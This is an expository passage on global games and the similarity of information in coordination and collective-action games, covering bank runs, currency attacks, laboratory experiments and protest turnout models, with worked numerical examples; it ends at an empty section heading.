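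All these results require a player's signal to include everything she knows when she chooses. Basak and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Awaya and Krishna, in which two players receive signals in two periods before deciding whether to invest. In the good state, each signal is either a 1, which proves that the state is good, or a 0, which can also occur in the bad state. Investing pays only if the state is good and the other player invests too. For some costs and signals, there is an equilibrium in which each player invests after at least one 1. When the two players' signals in each period become more similar, the only equilibrium left may be one in which nobody invests.

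For example, suppose that in the good state each player's signal is 1 with probability 0.8 in each period. If the signals are independent, a player who has seen one 1 and one 0 believes that, in this state, the other player has seen at least one 1 with probability 0.96. Now suppose the probability that both signals in a period are 1 rises from 0.64 to 0.68, and the probability that both are 0 rises from 0.04 to 0.08. In the period where she has a 0, the probability that the other player also has a 0 rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the period where she has a 1, the probability that the other player has a 0 falls only from 0.2 to 0.15. The probability that the other player has seen no 1 at all therefore rises from 0.04 to 0.06, so making the signals more similar in each period has not made the players' complete histories more similar.

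### Which equilibrium should a regulator expect?

Every old cutoff equilibrium remains an equilibrium after a cCAD increase, and new ones may appear, so the highest equilibrium participation cannot fall and the lowest cannot rise. The smallest equilibrium run on a bank may therefore become smaller, and the largest may become larger. The change in information can help or hurt the bank, depending on which equilibrium the depositors play.

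Suppose a regulator expects the worst equilibrium, and depositors have the more correlated signals, under which only the small run is possible. The signals become still more similar if we move a probability of 0.04 from (middle, high) to (middle, middle) and another 0.04 from (high, middle) to (high, high). The row for the middle signal becomes (0.08, 0.10, 0.12). If the other depositor stays only on a high signal, a depositor with a middle signal believes the other will stay with probability 0.4, and her expected payoff from staying is −0.1. The large-run equilibrium now exists, and the expected number of runners in the worst equilibrium rises from 0.92 to 1.04. This regulator should want depositors to have more diverse sources of information.

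A regulator who expects the best equilibrium should want the opposite. Suppose the rows of the table are (0.06, 0.16, 0.08), (0.16, 0.06, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.08, 0.24), with the same totals as before. A depositor with a middle signal then believes the other has a middle or high signal with a probability of only 0.467, so the small-run equilibrium does not exist. Moving 0.04 from (low, middle) to (low, low), and 0.04 from (middle, low) to (middle, middle), raises that probability to 0.6. Staying after a middle signal is now worth 0.1 if the other depositor does the same, so the small-run equilibrium exists. The expected number of runners in the best equilibrium falls from 1.04 to 0.92.

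The theorems don't show which of these regulators is right, because they describe the set of equilibria and not how depositors choose among them. They are also about expected participation, which for a given cutoff depends only on the marginals. A regulator might care more about the chance that everyone runs at once, which can change even if the equilibrium does not. In the small-run equilibrium of the original example, the probability that both depositors run when θ is ½ rises from 0.10 to 0.14 under the more correlated signals. Higher correlation removes the large-run equilibrium, but if the bank can survive one withdrawal and not two, it also makes failure slightly more likely in the equilibrium that remains.

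## An investment or currency attack: how the precision of signals moves the cutoff

In the bank example, the depositors' signals became more or less alike while each signal stayed equally informative about the bank. In a global game, where each player has a noisy private signal, greater precision changes both how informative the signals are and how alike they are. More precise private signals can make players bolder or more cautious, depending on the public outlook they share beforehand. They raise the cutoff if that outlook is good and lower it if it is bad.

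### The investment game

Each member of a large population decides whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays

θ − 1 + l,

where l is the share of the population that invests. If everyone knew θ, there would be three cases. Below 0, investing loses money even if everyone invests. Above 1, it makes money even if nobody else does. Between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to invest and also for nobody to, although everyone would be better off in the first.

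In the version that Morris and Shin analyse, nobody knows θ. The public information is that θ is normally distributed with mean y and precision a, where precision means one divided by the variance. Each player also has a private signal x, which is θ plus independent normal noise of precision b. Her posterior mean, or best estimate of θ, is

m = (ay + bx)/(a + b).

Suppose all the others invest when their posterior means are at or above a cutoff ρ. In terms of signals, they invest when x is at or above

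k = ρ + (a/b)(ρ − y).

A player with posterior mean m expects another player's signal to be m on average, with variance 1/(a+b) + 1/b. The first term is her remaining uncertainty about θ, and the second is the other player's noise. She therefore believes that any other player stays out with probability

Φ( (k − m) √( b(a+b)/(a+2b) ) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative standard normal distribution. In a large population, this probability is also the share she expects to stay out, so her expected gain from investing is m minus this expression. The gain rises with m, so ρ satisfies both equilibrium constraints if a player with m = ρ is exactly indifferent. Setting m = ρ and substituting for k gives

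ρ = Φ( √γ (ρ − y) ), with γ = a²(a+b) / ( b(a+2b) ).

Suppose that y = 0.6 and a = 1, so that the public outlook is fairly good.

| Precision of private signals (b) | γ | Cutoff in posterior means (ρ) | Cutoff in signals (k) | Probability that a player invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 0.28 | −1.01 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 54% |

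At b = 1, a player at the cutoff has a signal of 0.30 but estimates θ at 0.45, because she gives equal weight to the public mean. She expects the others' signals to be about 0.45 too, above her own, so she thinks that 55% of them will invest. This makes her indifferent, since 0.45 − 1 + 0.55 = 0. At b = 100, she relies almost entirely on her own signal and has little reason to think the others' signals are higher. She expects only about half of them to invest, so she requires an estimate of about ½. If y is 0.4 instead, the effect of precision is reversed. The signal cutoff falls from 0.70 at b = 1 to 0.50 at b = 100, and better private information makes investment more likely.

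### When the cutoff is unique

The equation for ρ has a single solution if its right-hand side never rises faster than its left-hand side, which has a slope of 1. The slope of the right-hand side is √γ times the standard normal density, which is at most 1/√(2π), so the slope never exceeds √(γ/(2π)). There is therefore exactly one cutoff if γ ≤ 2π, or about 6.28. If γ is larger, there are several cutoffs for values of y close enough to ½. With a = 1, the condition γ ≤ 2π holds whenever b is at least 0.142, so the cutoff can be unique even when private signals are much less precise than the public information.

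When γ ≤ 2π, the cutoff equilibrium is the only equilibrium of any kind. The proof uses iterated elimination of dominated strategies, which follows two sequences of best replies, as in the two-player game of complements. Here the sequences start from the regions where one action is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Take y = 0.6 and a = b = 1 again. Players with a posterior mean below 0 never invest, and those with a posterior mean above 1 always do. Even if all the others invest whenever their posterior means are above 0, investing is worthwhile only for a player whose posterior mean is above 0.25. Further rounds raise this lower bound to 0.35, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.44, while the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.48. Both bounds converge to 0.45.

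The process needs each action to be dominant in some states, but these states can be very unlikely. However precise the signals are, a player near the cutoff has to consider what others believe about others' beliefs, and a long enough chain of such beliefs reaches a dominance region. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in games with two players and two actions, this elimination leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. In the investment game, investing is risk-dominant when θ is above ½.

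A similar rule holds in a large population. If public information is negligible, a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff learns nothing from it about how it ranks among all the signals, so every share of the others between 0 and 1 is equally likely to have a higher one. A player can find her equilibrium action by estimating θ, treating every value of l as equally likely, and choosing the better action. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian. They are incorrect away from the cutoff, but they still lead to the correct action.

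But precise information doesn't make the outcome efficient. When θ is between 0 and ½, almost nobody invests, even though almost everyone knows that investing would be profitable if everyone did it.

### The currency attack

The same reasoning applies to speculators deciding whether to attack a fixed exchange rate. Let θ be the strength of the economy. An attack succeeds if the share of speculators who sell the currency reaches a hurdle H(θ), which rises with θ. Each attacker pays a cost t and receives R(θ) if the attack succeeds. R falls as θ rises, because the currency of a stronger economy loses less value when it floats. Over a middle range of θ, an attack succeeds if and only if enough speculators expect it to. In earlier models, in which everyone knew θ, a change in expectations alone could therefore cause a crisis.

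Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), showed that a small amount of private noise leaves only one equilibrium. As in the earlier currency example, participating means not selling. A speculator at the cutoff treats every share of attackers as equally likely, so she expects an attack to succeed with probability 1 − H(θ). As the noise vanishes, the critical state θ* therefore solves

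(1 − H(θ*)) R(θ*) = t.

The 1998 article misstated this condition, and Frank Heinemann corrected it two years later.

Suppose that H(θ) = θ, that a successful attack always pays 1 and that t = 0.3. If everyone knew θ, an attack could succeed anywhere between 0 and 1. With slightly noisy signals, speculators attack when θ is below 0.7. If the central bank obtains a credit line that raises the hurdle by 0.1 in every state, the critical state falls to 0.6. The currency now survives between 0.6 and 0.7 because speculators do not attack there, so the credit line never has to defeat an attack in that range.

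Such strategic effects can be larger than the direct ones. In one of Morris and Shin's examples, creditors either renew a loan that pays 1 if a project succeeds, or take their collateral. The project fails if the share who refuse to renew exceeds θ/10, where θ has a standard normal distribution. More collateral reduces each creditor's loss if the project fails, but it also makes each creditor more willing to refuse renewal. With precise signals, the project fails when θ is below ten times the value of the collateral, so raising the collateral from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of failure from 50% to 84% and lowers the loan's initial value from 0.50 to 0.24.

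If one large speculator faces many small ones, the equilibrium that survives depends on payoffs and also on how precise the large speculator's information is compared with theirs, even as all the noise vanishes.

### Why public news has a larger effect

Public news moves the cutoff by more than its information about θ alone would. In the investment game with a = b = 1, if y falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the signal cutoff rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If players still required a posterior mean of only 0.45 to invest, the cutoff would rise only to 0.40, reflecting just the news about θ. The rest of the increase occurs because each player knows that everyone else has received the same bad news and become more reluctant to invest.

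Morris and Shin call the ratio of the full adjustment to the informational one the publicity multiplier. For a small change in y, it equals

(1 + (b/a)s) / (1 − s), with s = √γ φ(√γ(ρ − y)),

where φ is the standard normal density. At y = 0.6 and a = b = 1, the multiplier is about 2, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 2π with y = ½. Morris and Shin write that it is very small when private information is very accurate, but their formula implies this only for the size of the total adjustment. At b = 100, the same fall in y raises the signal cutoff by only 0.004, yet the informational adjustment is 0.001, so the multiplier is about 4.

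Public information can affect behaviour even when players have no use for it in estimating θ. Suppose both kinds of information become ever more precise while a²/b stays equal to a constant c. Private precision then grows much faster than public precision, so in the limit players ignore y when they estimate θ, but γ approaches c/2. With y = 0.6, the limiting cutoff is 0.46 if c = 1 and only 0.17 if c = 10. A player at the cutoff knows θ almost exactly, but because the public outlook is good, she still expects other players' signals to be a little higher than hers. The signals are so close together that this small difference has a large effect on how many players she expects to invest.

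The evidence from actual markets is indirect. Morris and Shin cite Chwe's study of television advertising during the Super Bowl, which viewers know many others are watching. Advertisers paid more per viewer for larger audiences if they were selling products that people prefer to buy when others do, such as Macintosh computers or beer, but not if they were selling batteries. Chwe had to judge which products people prefer to buy when others do, but he did so before looking at the prices.

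### How precise public information restores multiple equilibria

If private precision stays at b = 1 and public information becomes more precise, the cutoff at y = 0.6 remains unique until a reaches about 4.5, after which there are three. (The condition γ ≤ 2π fails earlier, at about a = 2.8, because it guarantees uniqueness for every y.) At a = 10, the three cutoffs in posterior means are almost 0, 0.64 and almost 1, which correspond to signals of about −6, 1 and 5. Since θ is very probably close to 0.6, in the first equilibrium almost everyone invests, and in the third almost nobody does.

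When a is this large, a player's estimate of θ stays close to y, and she can be fairly sure the others' estimates do too. If they invest at any estimate above 0, she expects nearly all of them to invest, and if they require an estimate near 1, she expects hardly any to. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, much as it would be if everyone knew θ. Iterated elimination begins as before, but the bounds stop moving before they meet.

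For payoffs that are not linear, Morris and Shin derive a sufficient condition for uniqueness:

a²/b < 2π(ε/K)².

Here K is the maximum rate at which the gain from investing rises with the share of investors, l, and ε is the minimum rate at which it rises with the state, θ. Stronger complementarity therefore makes uniqueness harder to guarantee. Because a is squared, a²/b rises even if public and private precision rise in proportion, and uniqueness eventually fails.

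This is a problem for applications to financial markets, where prices are public and reflect traders' private information, so more precise private signals can also make public information more precise. Morris and colleagues list this as a criticism of global games and cite several papers in which market prices coordinate traders and restore multiple equilibria. Whether private noise rules out self-fulfilling crises therefore depends on where the public information comes from.

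### Signals of unknown quality

So far the players have known how precise their signals are. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, lets b lie anywhere in a known range and assigns no probabilities to its possible values. Players judge each action by its lowest expected payoff over the range (maxmin expected utility). A signal of ambiguous quality can then have the opposite effect to one of low quality.

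In one of Ui's examples, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and it succeeds only if it is good and more than two-thirds of the players invest. An investor gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Each player receives a signal that is correct with probability p. If everyone knows that p is ½, the signals are worthless and there are two symmetric equilibria in pure strategies, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does. Suppose instead that p could be anything from ½ to 1. For a player with a bad signal, the worst case is that the signal is perfectly accurate, so she stays out. For a player with a good signal, the worst case is that signals are worthless. Half the others then have bad signals and stay out, and the project fails, so she stays out too. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which nobody invests.

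In the investment game, staying out always has a payoff of 0, so pessimism about signal quality counts only against investing. Ui proves that the highest equilibrium cutoff under ambiguity equals the highest cutoff that any known precision in the range would produce. With y = 0.6 and a = 1, signals known to have precision 0.25 give a signal cutoff of −1.01. If their precision could be anything from 0.25 to 100, the cutoff is 0.50. Low known quality makes players rely on the good public outlook, whereas ambiguous quality makes them more cautious. With y = 0.4, both raise the cutoff, but sufficiently low known quality produces several equilibria, while sufficiently ambiguous quality produces only one.

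The effect of ambiguity in Ui's model therefore depends on which action has a constant payoff. A speculator who does not attack a currency has a constant payoff, so news of more ambiguous quality makes a currency crisis less likely. A creditor who refuses to renew a loan also has a constant payoff, so such news makes a crisis more likely. Without ambiguity, only the difference between the payoffs of the two actions matters. These predictions depend heavily on the maxmin rule, under which a player gives full weight to the worst precision in the range. Ui cites a two-player laboratory experiment he ran with Kawagoe as supporting evidence.

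### Public and private information in the laboratory

Theory predicts a unique cutoff when players have sufficiently precise private signals, and several equilibria when everyone sees the state. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared the two cases experimentally and found only small differences in behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, describes 25 sessions with 15 participants each, for which they recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each of 16 rounds, the students made ten choices between a safe action and a risky one, which represented the attack. The safe action paid 20 in half the rounds and 50 in the others. The risky action paid a number Y between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the 15 chose it, and fewer were needed when Y was higher. In 13 sessions everyone saw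 Y, and in the other 12 each student saw a private signal within 10 points of it.

The theory requires very long chains of reasoning, but the students adopted cutoffs quickly. About 92% of the inexperienced students' strategies were consistent with a cutoff and avoided dominated actions. The table gives the average cutoffs that Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* reports for the standard sessions. The hurdle is the number of students who had to choose the risky action at a given Y for it to succeed.

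| Safe payoff | Hurdle | Best equilibrium if Y is public | Predicted with private signals | Observed, Y public | Observed, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | lower | 20 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| 20 | higher | 20 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| 50 | lower | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| 50 | higher | 50 | 66.0 | 53.2 | 57.0 |

The cutoffs rose with the safe payoff and with the hurdle, as the theory of global games predicts. But they were generally lower than predicted, so the students attacked more often and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. In two extra sessions with private signals and 40 rounds each, the cutoffs did not converge to the equilibrium.

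Controlling for the other conditions, private information raised the cutoff by 3.6 points. Since Y was uniform over a range of 80 points, making it public increased the chance of a successful attack by about 4.5 percentage points. Behaviour was no less predictable when Y was public, even though theory then allows several equilibria. In the earlier version, a single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones in 24 of 26 cases when Y was public, and in 9 of 24 cases with private signals. Some of that difference is due to random noise in the signals, but the cutoffs also varied no more across public sessions than across private ones.

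The belief that each of the other students will choose the risky action with probability ⅔ accounts for much of this. A student who holds it has best cutoffs of 23.5, 40, 50 and 52 in the table's four cases, which are close to the averages observed when Y was public. No single probability fits the sessions with private signals, though. The sessions had either a public Y or private signals. No student had both a noisy public signal and a private one, so the experiment did not test the condition γ ≤ 2π.

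### Do people respond to precision as predicted?

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020), Szkup and Trevino varied the precision of private signals directly, and the cutoff moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. They assigned 202 students at New York University to fixed pairs for 50 rounds. In each round, a student could take a risky action at a cost of 18. The action paid θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was positive and her partner also took the action. θ was normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 50.

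A mean of 50 is a good public outlook when the cost is only 18. As in the investment game with y = 0.6, players with noisy signals should rely on this outlook and use a low cutoff. More precise signals should raise the cutoff towards the risk-dominant value of 36.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed cutoff when students also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
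| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 | not tested |

In the sessions without questions about beliefs, the cutoffs for the two noisier signals did not differ significantly, but both were higher than the cutoff for the most precise signal. In the sessions with those questions, the cutoff fell steadily as precision rose. With no noise, more than 77% of students used the efficient cutoff of 18. Better information therefore moved students towards the equilibrium that is best for both players rather than the risk-dominant one. Students with the most precise signals earned 34.5 tokens per round on average, compared with 23.6 in the predicted equilibrium.

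The reported beliefs suggest why. Students estimated θ reasonably well. With the noisiest signals, they gave their own signal an average weight of 0.93, when the correct Bayesian weight was 0.86, and the error was smaller in the other cases. Their beliefs about their partners were much further from the theory. Relative to the equilibrium, they overestimated the chance that their partners would take the risky action when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were noisy. Near the cutoff, a player with more precise signals should still be unsure whether her partner's signal is above or below it. The students seem instead to have become more confident about their partners as they became more confident about θ.

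Szkup and Trevino add a bias of this kind to the model and show that it can reproduce the observed cutoffs. They devised it after seeing the first results, so the fit alone is weak evidence. The belief sessions were a separate test, but they had only 58 participants. Fixed pairs might also have learned to cooperate over 50 rounds, although a check with new partners every round gave similarly efficient cutoffs when signals were precise. Most standard models of imperfect reasoning do no better than the original theory, because they still predict convergence to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

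A later experiment also traces the problem to reasoning about other people. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, compared a game with a slightly modified version that was an individual decision. Participants acquired too much information in both versions, but relied too heavily on their private information only when their payoff depended on another player.

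## Protests and joint projects: when participants are tempted to free-ride

In the investment game, a player who stays out gains nothing from the success of those who invest. But if a protest brings down a bad government, the people who stayed home benefit as much as the protesters, even though only the protesters took on the effort and risk. Each citizen wants enough others to take part, but would rather they succeed without her. The surer she is that others have seen the same good news, the surer she is that they will turn out. Their turnout may make her own effort count, or it may make it unnecessary. In *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, Basak and colleagues show that the effect of more similar information on participation depends on how many people must take part for the protest to succeed.

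### A project for two

In their smallest example, two colleagues decide separately whether to work on a project that is equally likely to be good or mediocre. Working costs c. If both work, they certainly finish the project, and if only one works, that colleague finishes it with probability q. A finished good project is worth 1 to each of them, whoever did the work. A mediocre or unfinished project is worth nothing.

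Suppose that each participant always receives a low signal if the project is mediocre, and receives a high signal with probability 0.4 if it is good. A high signal therefore proves that the project is good, while after a low signal the probability that it is good is 0.375. If working has a cost of 0.5, nobody works after a low signal.

After a high signal, what matters is the difference that one's own work makes. If the other colleague works too, it raises the chance of completion from q to 1. If not, it raises the chance from 0 to q. Let P be the probability that the other also has a high signal, and suppose that each works after a high signal. This is an equilibrium if

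(1 − q)P + q(1 − P) ≥ c.

If the signals are independent in the good state, P is 0.4. If instead the probability that both are high rises from 0.16 to 0.24, and the probability that both are low rises from 0.36 to 0.44, each colleague still receives a high signal with probability 0.4, but P rises to 0.6.

| Chance that one worker is enough (q) | Value of working, P = 0.4 | Value of working, P = 0.6 | Both work after a high signal, at c = 0.5 |
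|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | becomes an equilibrium |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | stops being an equilibrium |

The same change in information creates one equilibrium and eliminates the other. A colleague's work adds little unless the other also works when q is 0.2, but adds little if the other does work when q is 0.8. In the general model's notation, the gain from working is qθ − c + (1 − 2q)θA, where θ is 1 for a good project and 0 for a mediocre one. The factor β(θ) is (1 − 2q)θ, so the choices are complements if q is below ½ and substitutes if it is above, and similarity has no effect if q is exactly ½.

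Some work continues at q = 0.8. With P = 0.6, there is one equilibrium in which only one colleague ever works, and another in which each works with probability 5/6 after a high signal. The highest expected number of workers on a good project therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.67. At q = 0.2, this number rises from zero to 0.8, although nobody working is still an equilibrium.

A larger change can reverse the role of q. In the supplement to their article, Basak et al. set c at 0.6 and the probability of a high signal in the good state at ⅓. It is then an equilibrium for both colleagues to work after a high signal only if q is at least 0.8 when signals are independent, or at most 0.4 when they are identical. In intermediate cases, where P is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, it is not an equilibrium for any q.

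### Two groups and a regime

With only two people, one person's work either always encourages the other or always discourages her. In a larger population, both can happen in the same game. Basak and colleagues model two groups of people, such as the readers of two newspapers. Everyone in a group sees the same signal, but not the other group's. Each group's size is random with mean N, and nobody observes it.

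The regime falls if more than n people take part, where n is at least 1 and may itself be random. Its fall is worth θ to everyone, with θ equal to 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and each participant pays c. Since everyone receives the benefit, a citizen gains from participating only when she is pivotal, which here means that exactly n others take part. The probability of this depends on which groups turn out:

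- Λ(both) is the probability that she is pivotal when both groups participate.
- Λ(own) is the probability when only her own group participates.
- Λ(other) is the probability when only the other group does.

The model assumes that Λ(other) is no larger than the larger of the other two.

Write μ(s) for the probability of the good state after signal s, and π(s) for the probability, in that state, that the other group has a signal at which it participates. There are again two constraints:

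- Participation: μ(s) ( π(s)Λ(both) + (1 − π(s))Λ(own) ) ≥ c at every signal at which her group participates.
- Non-participation: μ(s)π(s)Λ(other) ≤ c at every signal at which her group stays out.

The left-hand sides differ because a citizen takes her own group's behaviour as given. If her group stays out, she can be pivotal only if the other group turns out.

Suppose each group's size follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20. A member then has the same beliefs about the number of others in her own group as about the size of the other group, so Λ(own) and Λ(other) are equal. Each group receives the signals from the project, so a high signal proves the state is good, and participation costs 0.03. The last two columns show the value of participating after a high signal when both groups participate only after that signal.

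| People needed | Λ(own) | Λ(both) | Value of participating, π = 0.4 | Value of participating, π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.0669 | 0.0012 | 0.0406 | 0.0274 |
| 41 | 0.00003 | 0.0629 | 0.0252 | 0.0378 |

If 24 protesters are enough to bring down the regime, there is an equilibrium in which each group protests after a high signal under the original information, but not when signals are more similar. If 41 are needed, this equilibrium exists only when signals are more similar. Each group of 20 gets a high signal with probability 0.4 in the good state, so expected turnout in that state is 16 whenever the equilibrium exists.

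### Encouragement and discouragement

Basak and colleagues call the environment one of encouragement if Λ(both) is larger than Λ(own), meaning that a participant is more likely to make a difference when the other group turns out too. They call it one of discouragement if Λ(both) is smaller.

When the other group participates, protesting becomes less attractive to a person if her own group is already protesting, but more attractive if her group is at home. Discouragement is therefore not simply a game of substitutes. For example, take the regime that falls to 24 people, and suppose that signals are more similar and only the first group protests after a high signal. A member of the second group with a high signal values joining at 0.6 × 0.0669 = 0.0401, which is more than the cost, so she joins. But if her whole group protests after a high signal, the value is only 0.0274, and she prefers to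 stay at home. Neither arrangement is an equilibrium, and in any pure-strategy equilibrium nobody protests.

Under the original signals, the two values were 0.0268 and 0.0406, so both arrangements were equilibria. Greater similarity eliminates both, one because bystanders would now be useful enough to join and the other because participants would now add too little to keep protesting. If people can randomize, there is still an equilibrium in which each person who receives a high signal protests with probability of about 0.72, giving an expected turnout of about 12.

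For Poisson groups and a fixed n, the boundary between the two environments has a simple formula. The probability that a Poisson variable with mean m equals n is e^(−m)mⁿ/n!. Its mean is N if one group participates and 2N if both do, so there is encouragement when

e^(−2N)(2N)ⁿ > e^(−N)Nⁿ.

This simplifies to 2ⁿ > e^N, or n > N/ln 2. With N = 20, the boundary is about 29. At n = 28, Λ(own) is 0.018 and Λ(both) is 0.010, while at n = 29 they are 0.013 and 0.014. A regime that can withstand a typical protest by one group can therefore still be in the discouragement region. With other distributions, a tougher regime still favours encouragement if Λ(both) − Λ(own), once positive, stays positive as the regime gets tougher.

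### What more similar information does to turnout

The first of Basak and colleagues' two theorems is about encouragement. If signals become more similar in the CAD order, so that each group thinks the other is more likely to have the same signal, then the highest equilibrium turnout in the good state rises or stays the same.

The proof begins by showing that the maximal equilibrium is symmetric. It takes any equilibrium and has both groups participate at every signal where either did. Each participant now expects the other group to turn out at more signals, and since Λ(both) is larger than Λ(own), the value of participating cannot fall. If someone would now like to join at a signal where their group stays out, the proof adds that signal for both groups. The participation constraint holds there too, because Λ(both) is at least as large as Λ(other). Since there are finitely many signals, the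 process ends at a symmetric equilibrium with at least as much turnout as the original.

This strategy profile is still an equilibrium after the information changes, for the same reason as in a coordination game. At signals where the groups participate, π rises, which moves weight from Λ(own) to the larger Λ(both). At the other signals, π falls. Expected turnout under a given strategy does not change, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one.

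In a discouragement environment, the same increase in π makes participants less willing to take part, and the maximal equilibrium may fail. Turnout need not fall as a result, because a different equilibrium with even more participation may appear. The second theorem excludes this by assuming what Basak and colleagues call condition M. Under the original information, every arrangement with more turnout than the maximal equilibrium must fail for at least one of these reasons:

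- At some signal at which both groups are supposed to participate, a participant would rather stay out.
- At some signal at which just one group is supposed to participate, a member of the other group would rather join.

More similar information makes both problems worse, so no such arrangement can become an equilibrium. The highest equilibrium turnout therefore falls or stays the same.

Condition M is hard to check directly because it refers to the equilibria themselves, but it holds in a simple case. Under discouragement, a participant can expect a benefit of at most μ(s)Λ(own). If it is an equilibrium for both groups to participate at every signal where this bound is at least c, no larger equilibrium is possible. The regime that falls to 24 people is an example, since participation after a low signal is worth at most 0.375 × 0.0669 = 0.025.

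Both theorems are about pure strategies. In their 2024 working paper, Basak and colleagues write that this restriction loses nothing under encouragement, because the equilibrium with the most participation is always pure. For Poisson groups, this is true if n is at least 2N, but it can be false for smaller n. With n = 35, a cost of 0.024 and the original signals, participation is worth only 0.0198 if everyone with a high signal participates. If each of them participates with a probability of about 0.95, the two groups' combined expected turnout is 38, which is closer to 35, and participation is worth exactly its cost. The equilibrium with the most participation is then mixed.

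With more than two groups, some cases fit neither environment. As more groups turn out, the probability of being pivotal typically rises and then falls, and no order of similarity can rank the incentives in all these cases. Basak and colleagues obtain similar results when a citizen's probability of being pivotal is highest, or lowest, with every group participating.

### Why the best equilibrium may not use a cutoff

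Under encouragement, the maximal equilibrium uses a cutoff, as in games of complements, if the signals satisfy a mild condition. The first theorem then requires only the weaker cCAD order. Under discouragement, people in the maximal equilibrium may participate after a middling signal but stay home after a better one.

Suppose Λ(own) and Λ(other) are 0.04, Λ(both) is 0.01 and the cost is 0.0145. In the good state, each group has a low, middle or high signal with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.2, independently of the other. The posterior probabilities of the good state are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. If both groups participate only after the middle signal, π is 0.5. Participating after that signal is worth 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.015, which exceeds the cost. After a high signal, a member of a group that stays out values joining at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.014, which is less than the cost, so she stays out too. This is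 an equilibrium, and expected turnout in the good state is N.

If both groups participated after a high signal too, π would be 0.7. Participating after a middle signal would then be worth only 0.0114, and the arrangement would fail. In the best cutoff equilibrium, players participate only after a high signal, and expected turnout is 0.4N.

People seem unlikely to play an equilibrium in which the groups with the best news stay home, and many models allow only cutoff strategies. When only cutoff strategies are allowed, Basak and colleagues' second theorem also holds with the cCAD order.

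### When intermediate similarity is best

If condition M fails, more similar information can raise turnout even under discouragement. An arrangement may have failed only because someone wanted to join at a signal where both groups were supposed to stay at home. With more similar information, she is less confident that the other group will turn out, so she no longer wants to join and the arrangement can hold.

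The supplement has an example with three signals. Λ(own) and Λ(other) are 0.042 and Λ(both) is 0.02. In the good state, the probabilities of a low, middle and high signal are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and the posteriors are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.9. Let the cost be 0.0091. (The supplement uses 0.009, but at that cost one constraint holds with equality and the example does not quite work.)

If both groups participate after a middle or high signal and the signals are independent, someone with a low or middle signal expects the other group to turn out with probability 0.75. Adding 0.05 to the probabilities of (low, low) and (middle, middle), and subtracting 0.05 from those of (low, middle) and (middle, low), lowers this probability to 0.55 for someone with a low signal and raises it to 0.92 for someone with a middle one.

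| | Independent signals | Intermediate similarity | Identical signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of joining, low signal (at most 0.0091) | 0.00945 | 0.00693 | 0 |
| Value of participating, middle signal (at least 0.0091) | 0.01148 | 0.00983 | 0.00900 |
| Value of participating, high signal (at least 0.0091) | 0.02295 | 0.02295 | 0.01800 |
| Equilibrium? | no | yes | no |
| Highest equilibrium turnout in the good state | 0.9N | 1.5N | 0.9N |

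People with low signals want to join when signals are independent, and people with middle signals stay at home when signals are identical, because they know that the other group is coming. In both cases, no pure-strategy equilibrium can achieve more than participation after a high signal alone. Moving any probability between about 0.007 and 0.072, instead of 0.05, would also work. No information structure with these marginals can do better than 1.5N in pure strategies. This is because, if one group always turned out, people in the other group with a middle signal would want to join if their group stayed at home and to stay at home if it joined.

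More generally, a designer who wants the highest turnout in the good state does best with identical signals under encouragement. Under discouragement, independent signals are at least as good as any more similar ones if they satisfy condition M. Basak and colleagues compare only signals that are at least as similar as independent ones, and note that some negative dependence might be even better.

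### Similarity in the bad state

So far, only similarity in the good state has mattered, because a change of regime in the bad state brought neither benefit nor harm. If such a change does harm, similarity in the bad state also matters, with the opposite effect. A participant then has to consider that she may be pivotal in causing a harmful change.

In a numerical version of the joint project, each colleague loses 1 if a bad project is completed. A high signal has probability 0.6 in the good state and 0.15 in the bad one, and after a high signal the project is good with probability 0.8. The signals are independent in the good state. Making them more similar in the bad state raises the chance that a colleague with a high signal is matched by the other from 0.15 to 0.65. If one person working alone finishes the project with probability q = 0.2, this change lowers the value of working from 0.39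 to 0.33, because a colleague working on a bad project is now more likely to have the help needed to finish it. At q = 0.8, the change raises the value from 0.21 to 0.27, because the other colleague would probably have finished the bad project anyway.

With two groups, more similar information in the bad state lowers the highest turnout under encouragement and raises it under discouragement, if those who stay out would not be tempted to join anyway. A technology that makes information more similar only when the government is good could therefore reduce the size of protests against a strong government.

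### Turnout, success and press freedom

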